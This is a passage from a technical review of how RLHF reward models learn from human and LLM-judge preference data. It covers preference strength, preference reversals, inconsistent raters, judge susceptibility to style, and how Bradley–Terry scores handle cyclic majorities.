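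The most direct test used pairs of models that differed on only three prompts, few enough for a labeller to say which model they preferred overall. Training on the amounts favoured the labeller's choice in 90% of 401 cases, and DPO, which uses only comparisons, did so in 83%. The two methods disagreed in only 48 cases, so comparisons alone were usually enough, but in those cases training on the amounts matched the labeller's choice far more often.

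In a larger experiment with simulated labels, training on exact differences in reward produced a 50% higher average reward than training on choices. Christiano and colleagues had found that choices worked better for simulated robots, but their reward model had to predict the reward of each clip. Whitfill and Slocum's labels gave the difference in reward between two answers, which may be easier to learn.

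The results with real labels are weaker. On held-out pairs, the two trained chatbots favoured the labellers' choice about equally often, 51.6% of the time with amounts and 51.1% without, where chance is 50%. Giving more weight to pairs with larger amounts raised these figures to 56.7% and 52.8%. DPO did better where the answers differed only in style, with 66.7% against 55.6%. Whitfill and Slocum predicted this pattern, but both chatbots had learned very little from the data.

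### Getting strength from comparisons

Willingness to pay is still a judgement about a pair, so Whitfill and Slocum's argument supports asking for more detail in a comparison and gives no particular reason to rate each answer alone. Their own test suggests a way around the proof, because the labellers' final verdict on the two models was itself a comparison. The two developers in the proof agree about every pair of answers to the same prompt, but they would disagree if asked to compare the complete packages. However, Whitfill and Slocum point out that a labeller might need weeks to decide between two real chatbots.

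Choosing the comparisons carefully can make them more informative. *Learning Linear Utility Functions From Pairwise Comparison Queries* (Ge, Juba and Vorobeychik, 2024) studies a person whose preferences depend on a weighted sum of features, such as accuracy and style. An algorithm can learn to predict the person's other choices from comparisons already in a dataset, but for many datasets it can't recover the weights without strong assumptions, even if the labels contain no errors. For example, if one answer in every pair is both more accurate and better written, any positive weights fit the data equally well. An algorithm that picks its own questions can ask the person to choose between a more accurate answer and a better-written one, and Ge and colleagues prove that it can learn the weights efficiently.

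Feng, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing Comparisons*, get at strength more directly with what they call a distinguishability query. The labeller sees two pairs, says which pair is easier to tell apart, and then gives a preference for that pair only. If A and B are easier to tell apart than C and D, the algorithm infers that

|r(A) − r(B)| > |r(C) − r(D)|.

Enough answers of this kind show how large the gaps are relative to one another, even though the labeller never gives a number. The labeller also avoids the harder of the two comparisons. In simulated tasks where robots learned to move or handle objects, Feng and colleagues found that the method learned faster than earlier ones.

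*ResponseRank* (2025) uses the time a labeller takes to choose, on the assumption that people decide faster when they strongly prefer one option. In simulations, it was better than Bradley–Terry at recovering the strength of preferences and predicting new choices. Its advantage shrank as the timing became noisier, and real labellers also take longer when answers are long or when they are interrupted, for example by a phone call.

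Neither method fully answers Whitfill and Slocum. A spelling mistake can be easier to spot and quicker to reject than a wrong dose without being a worse error. Ease and speed are probably good guides to importance when a robot's movements differ in one obvious respect, such as how far it walked, but they are worse guides when a chatbot's answers differ in kind.

### Preferences that change with the question

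Asking for a number can also reverse the preference. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bets and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, had 261 male undergraduates choose one bet from each of several pairs and later price each bet separately. One bet in each pair offered a high chance of a modest win, and the other a lower chance of a larger one. Students who chose the safer bet often put a higher price on the riskier one.

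Lichtenstein and Slovic interviewed one student about these two bets:

| | Chance to win | Chance to lose | Average result | His three bids |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bet A | 11/36 to win 1,600 points | 25/36 to lose 150 | 385 points | 500, 650, 550 |
| Bet B | 35/36 to win 400 points | 1/36 to lose 100 | 386 points | 400, 400, 400 |

The bets are worth almost exactly the same on average. He chose B all three times, but his lowest bid for A was higher than his highest bid for B. When the interviewer asked, he said he was satisfied with both his bids and his choices.

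Treating the bids as preferences produces a cycle. He prefers B to A, prefers A to 450 points for certain (since he bid at least 500 for it), and prefers 450 points to B (since he bid only 400). But he never chose between a bet and a certain sum, so the cycle may result only from combining two ways of asking.

Lichtenstein and Slovic think the reversal happens because people price a bet by starting from the amount they could win and adjusting it downwards for the odds and the possible loss, but don't adjust far enough. A choice between two bets has no such starting point. Reversals also appeared when the students played for money, and their later study, *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, found them among casino patrons in Las Vegas. Inexperience and lack of money at stake therefore can't be the whole explanation.

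If this explanation is right, the distortion in these experiments, which critics of comparison often cite, is in the prices. A developer who asked labellers how much they would pay for a better answer might get the same distortion, because labellers might start from one striking feature of the answer when setting a price.

When people price options instead of choosing between them, they give a number and they look at one option at a time. *How does preference reversal appear and disappear?* tests these two differences separately. People preferred riskier gambles when they saw the gambles separately and safer ones when they saw them together, whether they were choosing or setting a price. In these experiments, preferences depended on whether people saw the options side by side, rather than on whether they gave a number.

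Hsee (1996) had found the same kind of reversal without any gambling. He asked people what they would pay for second-hand music dictionaries. One had 10,000 entries and looked like new, and the other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. People who saw only one dictionary offered more, on average, for the intact one, but people who saw both offered more for the one with 20,000 entries. Marginal Revolution's *On Preferring A to B, while also preferring B to A* (2018) gives the simplest explanation, that most people have no idea how many entries a good dictionary has. Without the other dictionary beside it, 10,000 sounds like plenty, whereas a torn cover is obviously bad even without a comparison.

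Comparing answers could help labellers catch mistakes they would miss when judging one answer at a time. In an experiment by Hsee (1998), people judged a set of 24 intact dishes more favourably than a set with the same 24, seven more intact ones and a few broken ones. The larger set is at least as useful, since the owner can throw the broken pieces away. People made this mistake only when they saw one set at a time. Seeing two chatbot answers that give different doses of a medicine should help a labeller in a similar way, because the contradiction is a sign that one of them is wrong.

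Users usually read one answer at a time, while labellers who compare answers see them side by side. Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues (1999), in *Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options*, treat judging options together and judging them alone as distinct modes of evaluation. An answer with nine tips can look better than one with seven when both are on the screen, though a user who saw only the seven wouldn't notice that two were missing. Training on comparisons would then reward differences that users don't notice. This is good when the difference is in accuracy, since users need the correct dose whether or not they can recognise it, but when the difference is in length or polish, it may only teach the chatbot to pad its answers.

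### Answers with no preference behind them

The labeller may have had no preference before being asked. *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) takes this idea from research on opinion surveys. In the 1960s the political scientist Philip Converse found that people asked the same political question months apart often gave almost unrelated answers. He concluded that many of them had no opinion and had answered anyway.

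Ghafouri and colleagues looked for the same thing in two datasets. PRISM contains people's ratings of chatbot answers in conversation. For PluriHarms, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) had 100 people rate how harmful each of 150 prompts is, on a scale from 0 to 100.

They first looked at pairs of very similar items rated by the same person, and counted a pair as inconsistent if the ratings differed by 15 points or more. In PRISM, 20% of these pairs were inconsistent, and in PluriHarms, 36% were. An appendix reports about 55% for a much larger pool of PRISM pairs, so the rate depends heavily on how one counts.

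To rule out differences between the items, Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 cases in PRISM where someone had rated the same answer to the same prompt at least 15 points apart. One person rated a chatbot's reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. The researchers judged that in 25 of the 44 cases the person had no real preference, usually because the exchange was too trivial. In another 14, they thought people had made up their preferences on the spot, such as ratings of 87 and 54 for a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model. These figures can't be used to estimate how common such ratings are, because the researchers selected only inconsistent cases and sorted them by their own judgement.

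PluriHarms tested whether wording changed the ratings. For three pairs of prompts that the researchers considered equivalent, 17% of people's ratings differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version. But the rewording may have mattered, because only one version mentioned ignoring alarms, and people rated that version 15 points more harmful on average.

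They claim that filtering out inconsistent raters flips the majority harm label for 18.6% of prompts. They measured a person's inconsistency by dividing the variance of all that person's ratings on one theme, such as privacy, by the variance of random sets of the same person's ratings. They then drew five raters at a time and called a prompt harmful if most of the five rated it above 50. Compared with using all the raters, using only the more consistent half changed the label for 17 prompts, and using only the less consistent half changed it for 11.

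Seventeen of 150 prompts is 11.3%. The 18.6% figure appears to include the 11 prompts that flipped when only the inconsistent raters were kept, which is the opposite of filtering them out.

The measure of inconsistency is also questionable. Li and colleagues deliberately wrote prompts that range from harmless to clearly harmful. Someone who gives very different ratings to a mild question about privacy and a dangerous one will look inconsistent by this measure, while someone who rates everything about privacy as harmful will look consistent. This could also explain why the "consistent" raters gave harm ratings 13 points higher on average. Ghafouri and colleagues say nobody yet knows whether filtering raters this way would improve a reward model.

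All of these tests, including a follow-up survey of 15 people, used ratings. None asked anyone to choose between two answers. The results are therefore at least as much a problem for scoring as for comparing. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that comparing two concrete answers is sometimes more direct than answering an abstract survey question. Their advice to show labellers some items twice applies to either method.

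Wu (2026) studied forced choices in *Aligning to Illusions*. Fifty people picked the better of two chatbot answers and then explained why, but four times per person, the explanation page presented the rejected answer as the one they had chosen. They missed 91% of these swaps. One person picked an answer that connected the name Lucifer with the planet Venus but, when shown the other answer, which said that Lucifer is a planet, praised it as "specific and accurate".

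This is good evidence that people will explain choices they didn't make. It's weaker evidence that the choices meant nothing, because someone can have a reason for picking one of two unfamiliar paragraphs and forget a minute later which one they picked. Wu didn't ask anyone to choose again. More worryingly, the participants agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56% of the time, where chance would give 50%.

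Meaningless choices distort the size of the gaps between a reward model's scores more than the order of those scores. Wu randomly swapped labels in the training data of two reward models. The average gap between the scores of chosen and rejected answers halved when 16% of the labels were wrong for one model and 33% for the other, while accuracy changed much less.

The Bradley–Terry model predicts a similar effect. If 16% of labels flip at random, a 75% majority becomes 67% and the estimated gap falls from 1.10 to 0.71. A 95% majority becomes 81%, and its gap falls from 2.94 to 1.42. The better answer still wins in both cases, but the larger gap is only twice the smaller one, when it should be 2.7 times as large. Random choices therefore make Whitfill and Slocum's problem worse, because they make it harder to tell which improvements matter most.

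### When the judge is a language model

Developers increasingly use language models as judges in place of human labellers. Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, tested whether these judges are easier to mislead when comparing answers or when scoring them one at a time from 1 to 7. They took the answer a judge had rejected, had another model rewrite it in a more assertive, wordier or more flattering style without changing its facts, and asked the judge again. The judges reversed their verdicts in about 35% of cases when comparing answers and about 9% when scoring them.

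The judges also declared a tie in only 2–7% of comparisons between two answers that followed the formatting instructions equally well, although the prompt offered that option. When the same judges scored the answers separately, they gave both the same score 85–93% of the time.

A judge that gives nearly every answer the same score would also be hard to mislead, but useless. To check for this, Tripathi and colleagues wrote answers that broke one, two or all three of the instructions. When the style was left unchanged, both methods usually put the correct answer first. When the faulty answer sounded more assertive, comparisons became much less accurate, especially if it broke only one or two instructions, while the accuracy of scoring hardly changed. So the scores did respond to quality, at least when the difference was as clear as a broken instruction.

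This is the strongest experimental result in favour of scoring. In a simulated leaderboard, low-ranked chatbots rose sharply under pairwise judging once their answers sounded more confident. But the judges were four open models from 2024, not people. Shah and colleagues found that people made fewer errors when comparing than when scoring, so the better method may depend on who is judging. It may also depend on whether the greater danger is random error or a chatbot that has learned what the judge likes.

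### Collecting both

In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2025) describe how Nvidia had human labellers both score and compare answers. Three to five people rated each answer in a pair for helpfulness and other qualities on a five-point scale, then said which was better and whether it was slightly better, better or much better. The researchers didn't allow ties because they wanted the labellers to look harder for differences. The only alternative to choosing was to reject both answers as too bad to compare.

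The two kinds of label mostly agreed, with a correlation of 0.90 between the difference in helpfulness ratings and the strength of preference. When two answers had the same helpfulness rating, people still consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases, a difference that did not show on the five-point scale.

Forcing a choice also meant losing data. The researchers discarded 10% of the pairs because the labellers disagreed too widely, and excluded another 22% of samples because the preferences averaged out to roughly zero. Some pairs were still ties even without a tie button, and the researchers could find them because several people had labelled each pair.

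Nobody had previously compared reward models trained on ratings and on comparisons of the same answers, with each kind of label collected for its purpose. On RewardBench, a test of how often a reward model prefers the better of two answers, the results were:

| Training data | Score |
|---|---|
| Helpfulness ratings | 93.0 |
| Comparisons without strength | 91.5 |
| Comparisons with strength | 92.7 |
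| Ratings first, then comparisons with strength | 93.7 |

The best way of using strength was to multiply the usual loss by 1, 2 or 3, depending on how much better the labeller thought the answer was:

loss = −m log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)).

A further adjustment raised the combined model's score to 94.1, the highest on the benchmark at the time. The difference between ratings and comparisons that include preference strength is too small to matter. Adding strength to the comparisons helped more, which supports Whitfill and Slocum's general point, and it didn't require anyone to name a price.

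This experiment can't show whether people should judge answers separately or together, because the labellers had both answers in front of them when they gave the ratings. The ratings were also fresh in their minds when they compared the answers, which probably increased the agreement between ratings and comparisons. Collecting ratings along with comparisons still looks sensible, because the labellers have already read both answers and rating them takes relatively little extra effort.

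### Why ratings never form a cycle

One apparent advantage of ratings is that they cannot form a cycle. If a labeller gives A a 4, B a 3 and C a 2, then A ranks above C, even if the labeller would pick C when shown the two together. Because numbers are ordered, a reward model cannot reproduce a cycle either, but ratings keep cycles out of the data before training begins.

The absence of cycles in ratings therefore isn't evidence that people's preferences are coherent. Even random ratings never produce a cycle, although flipping a coin for each comparison sometimes does. The person who rated the same "Hello" exchange at 10, 50 and 100 couldn't have produced a cycle within any single set of ratings either. A labeller with a stable circular preference among A, B and C would have to rate them equally or put them in some order, so nobody could detect the circular preference from the ratings.

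Averaging ratings hides Condorcet cycles in the same way. Suppose the three voters with rotating rankings each give 5 to their first choice, 3 to their second and 1 to their third. Every option averages 3, so the averages show a tie instead of a cycle. If voter 1 gives B a 4 instead of a 3, B wins with an average of 3.33, even though two of the three voters still prefer A to B. This is a reasonable way to break the tie if voter 1 likes B a little more and a 4 means the same to everyone, but not if voter 1 just tends to give higher numbers.

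Amounts of money attached to pairs, by contrast, can form a cycle. A labeller might offer $1 to replace C with B, $1 to replace B with A, and $1 to replace A with C. Whitfill and Slocum's loss would then give all three answers the same score, just as Bradley–Terry does when three equal majorities form a cycle. The amounts can also reveal contradictions that don't show up in the choices alone. If the labeller offers $1 for each of the first two replacements but $5 to replace C with A directly, the choices are transitive, but the amounts are inconsistent because the two smaller steps total only $2.

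## The view that a single score is good enough when preferences cycle

A developer can fit Bradley–Terry scores even to comparisons that form a cycle, because training gives every answer a number whatever the labellers chose. Defenders of this practice accept that the scores will get some comparisons wrong, but think the scores match the labellers' choices closely enough to train a good chatbot.

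### The closest scores to a cycle

Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, work out what training does with data that no scores can fit. Take one pair of answers, and let p be the share of labellers who prefer the first answer and q the share that the scores predict. They prove that the average loss equals a constant plus the average, over all the comparisons in the dataset, of

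D = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of prediction error that is zero when q equals p and grows as they move apart. With enough data, training therefore finds the closest scores by this measure, even if no scores fit exactly. Each pair counts in proportion to how often labellers judged it.

In the earlier Condorcet cycle, two-thirds majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. If labellers compare each pair equally often, the best scores are tied and predict an even split on every pair, for a loss of ln 2, or 0.693. A model that could predict the two-thirds majority for each pair would have a loss of 0.637, the lowest possible.

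Tied scores don't predict a winner at all. A strict ranking does slightly better. A over B over C agrees with two thirds of the choices on the first two pairs and one third on the last, or 56% overall, whereas always betting on the majority would get 67%. The cost of using scores rises quickly as the majorities grow:

| Majority on each pair of the cycle | Loss with the best scores | Lowest possible loss | Choices the best ranking predicts | Choices the majorities predict |
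|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 0.693 | 0.688 | 52% | 55% |
| 60% | 0.693 | 0.673 | 53% | 60% |
| 67% | 0.693 | 0.637 | 56% | 67% |
| 80% | 0.693 | 0.500 | 60% | 80% |

A single score loses almost nothing when the majorities in a cycle are only 55%. Pooling transitive rankings can't produce a cycle with equal majorities above two thirds, so the majorities in the last row could only come from people whose own preferences are circular.

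A tie is also a reasonable result for a symmetrical cycle, because no answer does better overall than the others. The reinforcement learning step doesn't change the relative probabilities of tied answers. In practice, though, *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) points out that randomness in training will probably give one option a slightly higher score, and a weak penalty for drifting from the original model magnifies small gaps. With a penalty strength β of 0.01, a score gap of 0.05 makes the higher-scoring answer 148 times as likely as one that was equally likely before this step.

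Pukdee and colleagues tested their theorem on synthetic data. They took 16 items with known scores and distorted the choice probabilities so that no scores could match them exactly, but the original scores were still the closest fit. After about 131,000 comparisons, a model trained on the distorted data estimated the original scores about as accurately as one trained on undistorted data. But its predicted probabilities were still off by 6.6 percentage points on average, compared with 2.8 for the other model. More data improves the scores but doesn't remove the error that comes from using scores.

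### When labellers compare some pairs more than others

The scores tie only if labellers compare each pair equally often. Suppose they never compare C with A. The data then give 2-to-1 odds for A over B and for B over C, so the fit puts A's score ln 2 above B's and B's ln 2 above C's. This implies 4-to-1 odds for A over C, or 80% of people preferring A, when only a third do. If the chatbot starts out equally likely to give each answer and β is 1, training makes it give A 57% of the time and C 14%.

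Intermediate cases fall between these two results:

| Comparisons of C with A, for each comparison of the other pairs | Fitted ranking | Predicted share preferring A to C (true share 33%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | A, B, C | 80% |
| 0.1 | A, B, C | 74% |
| 0.5 | A, B, C | 58% |
| 1 | tie | 50% |
| 2 | C, B, A | 43% |

In the last row, the extra comparisons give C more wins and A more losses, so the fitted ranking agrees with only one of the three majorities, although C over A over B would agree with two. Developers rarely choose the comparison counts, which depend on which answers the chatbot happens to produce.

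Developers can also collect data in a way that rules out cycles. Pukdee and colleagues prove that Bradley–Terry fits exactly if the winning answer to each prompt comes from one source and the losing answer comes independently from another. For example, a strong model might write all the preferred answers and a weak model all the rejected ones. If s and w are the probabilities that the strong and weak models write a given answer, the odds of A over B are

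s(A)w(B) / (s(B)w(A)),

and multiplying such odds around a circle always gives 1. The resulting scores measure how much likelier the strong model is to write an answer than the weak one, which needn't match what people prefer. Independence also fails if someone produces the preferred answer by editing the rejected one, which Pukdee and colleagues give as a sign that Bradley–Terry may be the wrong model.

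### Ranking by total wins

When every pair of answers is compared equally often, the fitted scores rank the answers by total wins. At the best fit, each answer's predicted number of wins equals its actual number, because otherwise a small change in its score would lower the loss. An answer with a higher score has more predicted wins, so it also has more actual wins.

If the data are vote shares, an answer's total is the sum of its shares against each rival, which is the Borda count. *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* (Xiao, Shi and colleagues, 2025) credits the result for reward models to Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2024). If the developer first replaces the votes on each pair with a majority label, the total is the number of rivals the answer beats, which is the Copeland rule.

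The Borda count and the Copeland rule can disagree even when no preferences cycle. Suppose 51 of 100 labellers rank three answers A > B > C, 48 rank them B > C > A, and one ranks them C > B > A.

| Answer | Share against A | Share against B | Share against C | Borda total | Rivals beaten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 51% | 51% | 1.02 | 2 |
| B | 49% | – | 99% | 1.48 | 1 |
| C | 49% | 1% | – | 0.50 | 0 |

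A is the Condorcet winner and the first choice of most labellers, so majority labels rank A first. But fitting scores to the vote shares ranks B first and predicts that 67% of labellers will prefer B to A, when only 49% do.

*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* objects that standard RLHF can fail to choose an answer that most people rank first, or one that beats every rival. But B is a reasonable choice here, because nobody ranks it last, while 49 labellers rank A last. A developer who wants to avoid answers that many people dislike might well prefer B. This disagreement is about how to treat minorities, and it would remain even if nobody's preferences cycled.

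A more serious problem is that Borda totals depend on which other answers are in the pool. If the developer leaves out C, A beats B by 51 to 49. Adding near-duplicates, which chatbots often produce, can also change the result. Suppose the two-thirds cycle gains an answer C′ that is almost identical to C. This helps B because B usually beats C′, while A usually loses to it. The totals become 1.67 for B, 1.50 each for C and C′, and 1.33 for A.

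*Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025) proves that the standard method isn't robust to near-duplicates. It proposes a weighted fit that gives an answer less weight if it resembles others in the pool. Counting C and C′ as half an answer each would restore the tie.

### The part that scores cannot express

Logarithms make it possible to measure how cyclic a set of preferences is. Write a, b and c for the log-odds of A over B, B over C and C over A. If scores fit exactly, these are differences between scores, and they add up to zero around the circle. If they don't, let

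t = (a + b + c) / 3

and subtract t from each. What is left does add up to zero, so scores can reproduce it. The amount t is the cyclic remainder, which no scores can reproduce.

*Modeling cyclicality and intransitivity in paired comparisons data* (Singh and Davidov, 2026) describes this split for any number of options, using comparisons with numerical results. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) applies the same sum around a triangle to log-odds. In the two-thirds cycle, all three log-odds are ln 2, or 0.69. The remainder t is also 0.69, so it accounts for all of each log-odds value and the scores tie.

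The example with 51%, 51% and 99% gives a less obvious result. Its log-odds are 0.04 for A over B, 4.60 for B over C and −0.04 for C over A, so t is 1.53. That is more than twice the remainder in the two-thirds cycle, although the majorities here are perfectly transitive. Without the remainder, B is ahead of A by 1.49, so A's narrow majority over B exists only because of the cyclic part. (These gaps are larger than the ones Bradley–Terry training finds, because training measures errors in predicted probabilities rather than in log-odds.)

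Singh and Davidov conclude that preferences can have a cyclic part and still be transitive. If A is ahead of B, and B ahead of C, by the same score gap g, the cyclic part lowers the log-odds of A over C from 2g to 2g − t. A cycle appears only when t is more than 2g. Counting majority cycles can therefore miss much of what scores fail to express.

The number of ways preferences can depart from a single set of scores also grows with the number of answers. Nine answers make 36 pairs, but nine scores have only eight independent gaps, which leaves 28 dimensions for the cyclic part. The data could therefore contain many different cyclic patterns, though this doesn't mean that most real preferences are cyclic.

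Dong and colleagues prove that, if a reward model can tell all the answers apart, using the best scores raises the loss by at most one eighth of the average squared size of the cyclic part. For the two-thirds cycle, the bound is 0.060 and the actual increase is 0.057. Halving the cyclic part cuts the bound to a quarter. This is probably the best mathematical argument that a single score is good enough, because it means weak cycles worsen the fit very little.

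### A defence based on single labels

Xiao and colleagues ask why RLHF works so well if reward models break most of the rules that voting theorists consider essential. They explain that labelling costs money, so developers usually have only one person judge each pair. They assume that every pair of answers to a prompt gets exactly one label, and they allow the labels to form cycles.

With one label per pair, every vote share is either 0 or 1, and the Borda count and the Copeland rule give the same totals. An answer that beats all n − 1 rivals has the most wins, so it gets the highest score. If the labels form a consistent ranking, the totals run from n − 1 down to 0, and the scores reproduce that ranking. Xiao and colleagues conclude that reward modelling respects Condorcet winners and consistent majority rankings under realistic conditions. If three answers form a cycle, each has one win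 and they tie.

The assumption that someone labels every pair is doubtful. Sun, Shen and Ton (2025) say in *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-Based Large Language Model Alignment* that developers often have only N/2 comparisons for N answers, so each answer appears once. Two answers to a prompt can't form a cycle, so the theorem has no interesting consequence in that case.

Xiao and colleagues recognise this and point to OpenAI, which showed labellers more than two answers at once. But those labellers ranked the answers, which also rules out cycles. The theorem would matter for a dataset in which people judged each pair separately and only once.

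A more basic objection is that a "majority" of one person may not match the population. Return to the 100 labellers who mostly rank A first, and suppose a different, randomly chosen labeller judges each pair. The result is:

- A wins both its comparisons 26% of the time.
- B wins both its comparisons 49% of the time.
- C wins both its comparisons less than 1% of the time.
- The three labels form a cycle 25% of the time.

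The theorem guarantees that the scores reflect the recorded labels, but the population's Condorcet winner is the top answer in those labels only about a quarter of the time. If a reward model learns from many similar prompts, the single labels add up to the original vote shares, and B comes out ahead again. The labels also contain many cycles, even though the population's majorities have none and every labeller has a transitive ranking.

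Xiao and colleagues call the good properties of current practice "largely incidental" and recommend a change for developers who collect several labels per pair. In their proposal, Copeland RLHF, the developer takes the majority label for each pair and fits the scores to those labels. They prove that, when every labeller gives a complete ranking, this method respects unanimous preferences, majority first choices, Condorcet winners and consistent majority rankings.

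Copeland RLHF gives a 51% majority and a 99% majority the same label, so it discards the frequencies that Bradley–Terry uses to estimate the strength of a preference. If the majority labels form a consistent ranking, the loss also keeps falling as the gaps between scores widen, so there is no finite best fit. The size of the gaps then depends on when the developer stops training or on an added penalty.

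This conflicts with Xiao and colleagues' suggestion that if 60% of people prefer one answer and 40% prefer another, a fair chatbot might give the answers in those proportions. Scores fitted to the vote shares can achieve this, whereas scores fitted to the majority label push the chatbot towards giving the first answer every time. A developer has to decide whether the chatbot should pick a winner or reflect the range of opinion before saying that a single score is good enough.

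### What a neural reward model changes

So far, the fit has been able to set each answer's score separately. A neural reward model calculates every score from the same parameters, so changing one answer's score changes others. Sun and colleagues explain that this sharing is necessary because N/2 comparisons are far too few to estimate N separate scores, and the model also has to score answers that nobody has compared.

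Because a reward model shares parameters across prompts, a cycle can form even if no prompt has more than two answers. Labellers might prefer a concise answer to a detailed one on one prompt, a detailed answer to a chatty one on a second, and a chatty answer to a concise one on a third. If the model treats the prompts alike, it has to fit the same kind of cycle as before. The developer's sampling then determines how often labellers compare each pair of styles.

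Sun and colleagues also argue that a reward model doesn't need to predict probabilities accurately, as long as it puts answers in the right order. This is true for rejection sampling but not for the reinforcement learning step, which also uses the gaps between scores. Their argument assumes that labellers' noisy choices reflect a true score for each answer, so it gives no way to determine the right order when the preferences themselves are circular.

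Shared parameters can make a reward model reverse people's preferences even without a cycle. Suppose a model gives each answer a score proportional to its length, and everyone prefers a medium-length answer to a short or long one. The model can rank the answers from shortest to longest or the reverse, but it can't put the medium one first. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) shows that linear reward models, which add up weighted features, can contradict consistent majorities even when labellers compare every pair equally often.

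A single score can also contradict unanimous preferences. In *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) treat principles such as helpfulness and harmlessness as voters. An answer can be worse on every principle and still get the higher score. Hollender and Kraiczy explain that when the voters disagree, training penalizes a large score gap in either direction, which keeps the weights small. Comparisons that are common, or that involve very different answers, have the most influence over those weights, so a small difference on which all the voters agree can end up reversed.

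Making the model more flexible doesn't necessarily help. Hollender and Kraiczy construct similar failures for polynomials of any fixed degree and for neural networks with one hidden layer of fixed width and bounded parameters. They suspect the same is true of deeper networks, but haven't proved it. Their constructions show that such failures are possible, but not how common they are in trained reward models.

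Their remedy is to change the data. In the model's feature space, each comparison has a direction, which describes how the two answers differ, and a length, which measures how much. The researchers prove that if the comparisons cover all directions evenly and have equal lengths, a linear reward model keeps every unanimous preference, as long as the voters don't all want exactly the same thing. Covering all directions evenly isn't enough if the lengths vary. A developer could rescale the lengths, give more weight to rare directions, or collect more comparisons where data are scarce.

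Even perfectly balanced data don't guarantee that the model will follow majorities, and Hollender and Kraiczy doubt that it always should. If 51% of the votes favour one direction and 49% another, strict majority rule follows the first completely, then switches to the second when a few votes change, so a compromise may be more sensible.

In *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy (2026) measured reversals on real preferences. They used data from an experiment where groups of five people each ranked four statements written by a language model. From samples of 500 questions, they trained a linear Bradley–Terry model on numerical features of the statements. They also tried a linear program that can adjust each statement's score slightly during fitting, and that penalises both the adjustments and the preferences the linear score gets wrong. It discards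 the adjustments after fitting and keeps only the linear score.

| Preferences reversed | Bradley–Terry | Linear program |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimous | 2.2% | 0.4% |
| Other majorities | 22.7% | 1.7% |
| All | 17.5% | 1.4% |

Cycles can't explain these reversals, because Nasipuri and colleagues first dropped enough majority preferences to break every cycle. The second column shows that one linear score per statement could satisfy nearly all the remaining majorities, so most of Bradley–Terry's reversals came from how it fitted the scores. Both methods had 768 weights to adjust, and the researchers counted reversals among the preferences used for fitting, so the linear program's low figure doesn't show that it would predict new judgements equally well.

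Dong and colleagues argue that giving a reward model richer features can make cycles more of a problem. If the features don't distinguish A from C, the model has to give both the same score, which hides any cycle that runs through both. Better features separate the two answers and expose the cycle. The extra loss therefore has two parts, one from differences the features miss and one from cycles they reveal. On joke ratings, sushi rankings and judgements of chatbot answers, the first part fell and the second rose as the researchers added features. The total was often lowest at an intermediate number of features.

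This is less worrying for a single score than it sounds. Adding features can't raise the lowest total loss a model could reach, because the model can still produce every score it could produce without them. If the measured total loss rises, the fitting procedure is probably the cause. With richer features, cycles may turn out to account for a larger share of the remaining error, but the best possible scores are no worse.

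### How small the cyclic part has to be

The view that a single score is good enough depends on the factual claim that the cyclic part of people's preferences is small compared with the score gaps between the answers a chatbot might actually give. If two answers are otherwise level, a cyclic part of 0.2 produces a 55% majority, and a cyclic part of 0.7 produces a majority of two thirds. Either would have little effect if the score gap were 3, but with a gap of 0.1, either could easily make the majority prefer the lower-scoring answer.

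Measuring the cyclic part takes several labels on each pair in a triangle, because a single label doesn't show how large the majority is.

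## The view that cycles are real and the model should represent them

Some researchers think developers should stop forcing cyclic preferences into scores and instead train a model to predict the result of each comparison directly. Developers would then train the chatbot to give a mix of answers that no other answer beats on average. This is worth the trouble only if majority cycles are common among the answers a chatbot might give, and if a model that can represent them leads to a better chatbot.

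### Why more answers make a cycle more likely

Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) prove in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* that, as long as no pair is exactly tied, scores can agree with every majority if and only if the majorities contain no Condorcet cycle. If a majority prefers A to B, A only has to score higher, by any amount, so the scores don't have to follow Bradley–Terry. We already know that a cycle rules out such scores. If there is no cycle, some answer beats all the others, so we can give it the highest score, set it aside and repeat with the rest.

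They then work out how likely a cycle is when the same group of labellers ranks n answers. With at least three labellers, the probability of at least one majority cycle is at least

1 − c₁e^(−c₂n),

where c₁ and c₂ are positive constants. A cycle therefore becomes almost certain as n grows. The simplest version of the theorem assumes "impartial culture", in which each labeller independently picks a ranking at random and all rankings are equally likely.

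Majority cycles become more likely as the number of answers grows. Three labellers can rank three answers in 6³ = 216 ways, and 12 of these produce a majority cycle, so the chance of a cycle is 5.6% if all 216 are equally likely. If a larger set of answers is split into separate groups of three, each group has its own independent 5.6% chance, so the chance of at least one cycle is 44% with 30 answers and 99.7% with 300. The true figures are higher because answers from different groups can also form cycles.

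Real labellers don't rank at random, so Liu and colleagues extend the result to the Luce model, which allows some answers to be better than others. Each answer has a positive weight. A labeller picks a first choice with probability proportional to the weights, then picks a second from the remaining answers in the same way, and so on. Cycles still become almost certain if all the weights stay between two fixed limits.

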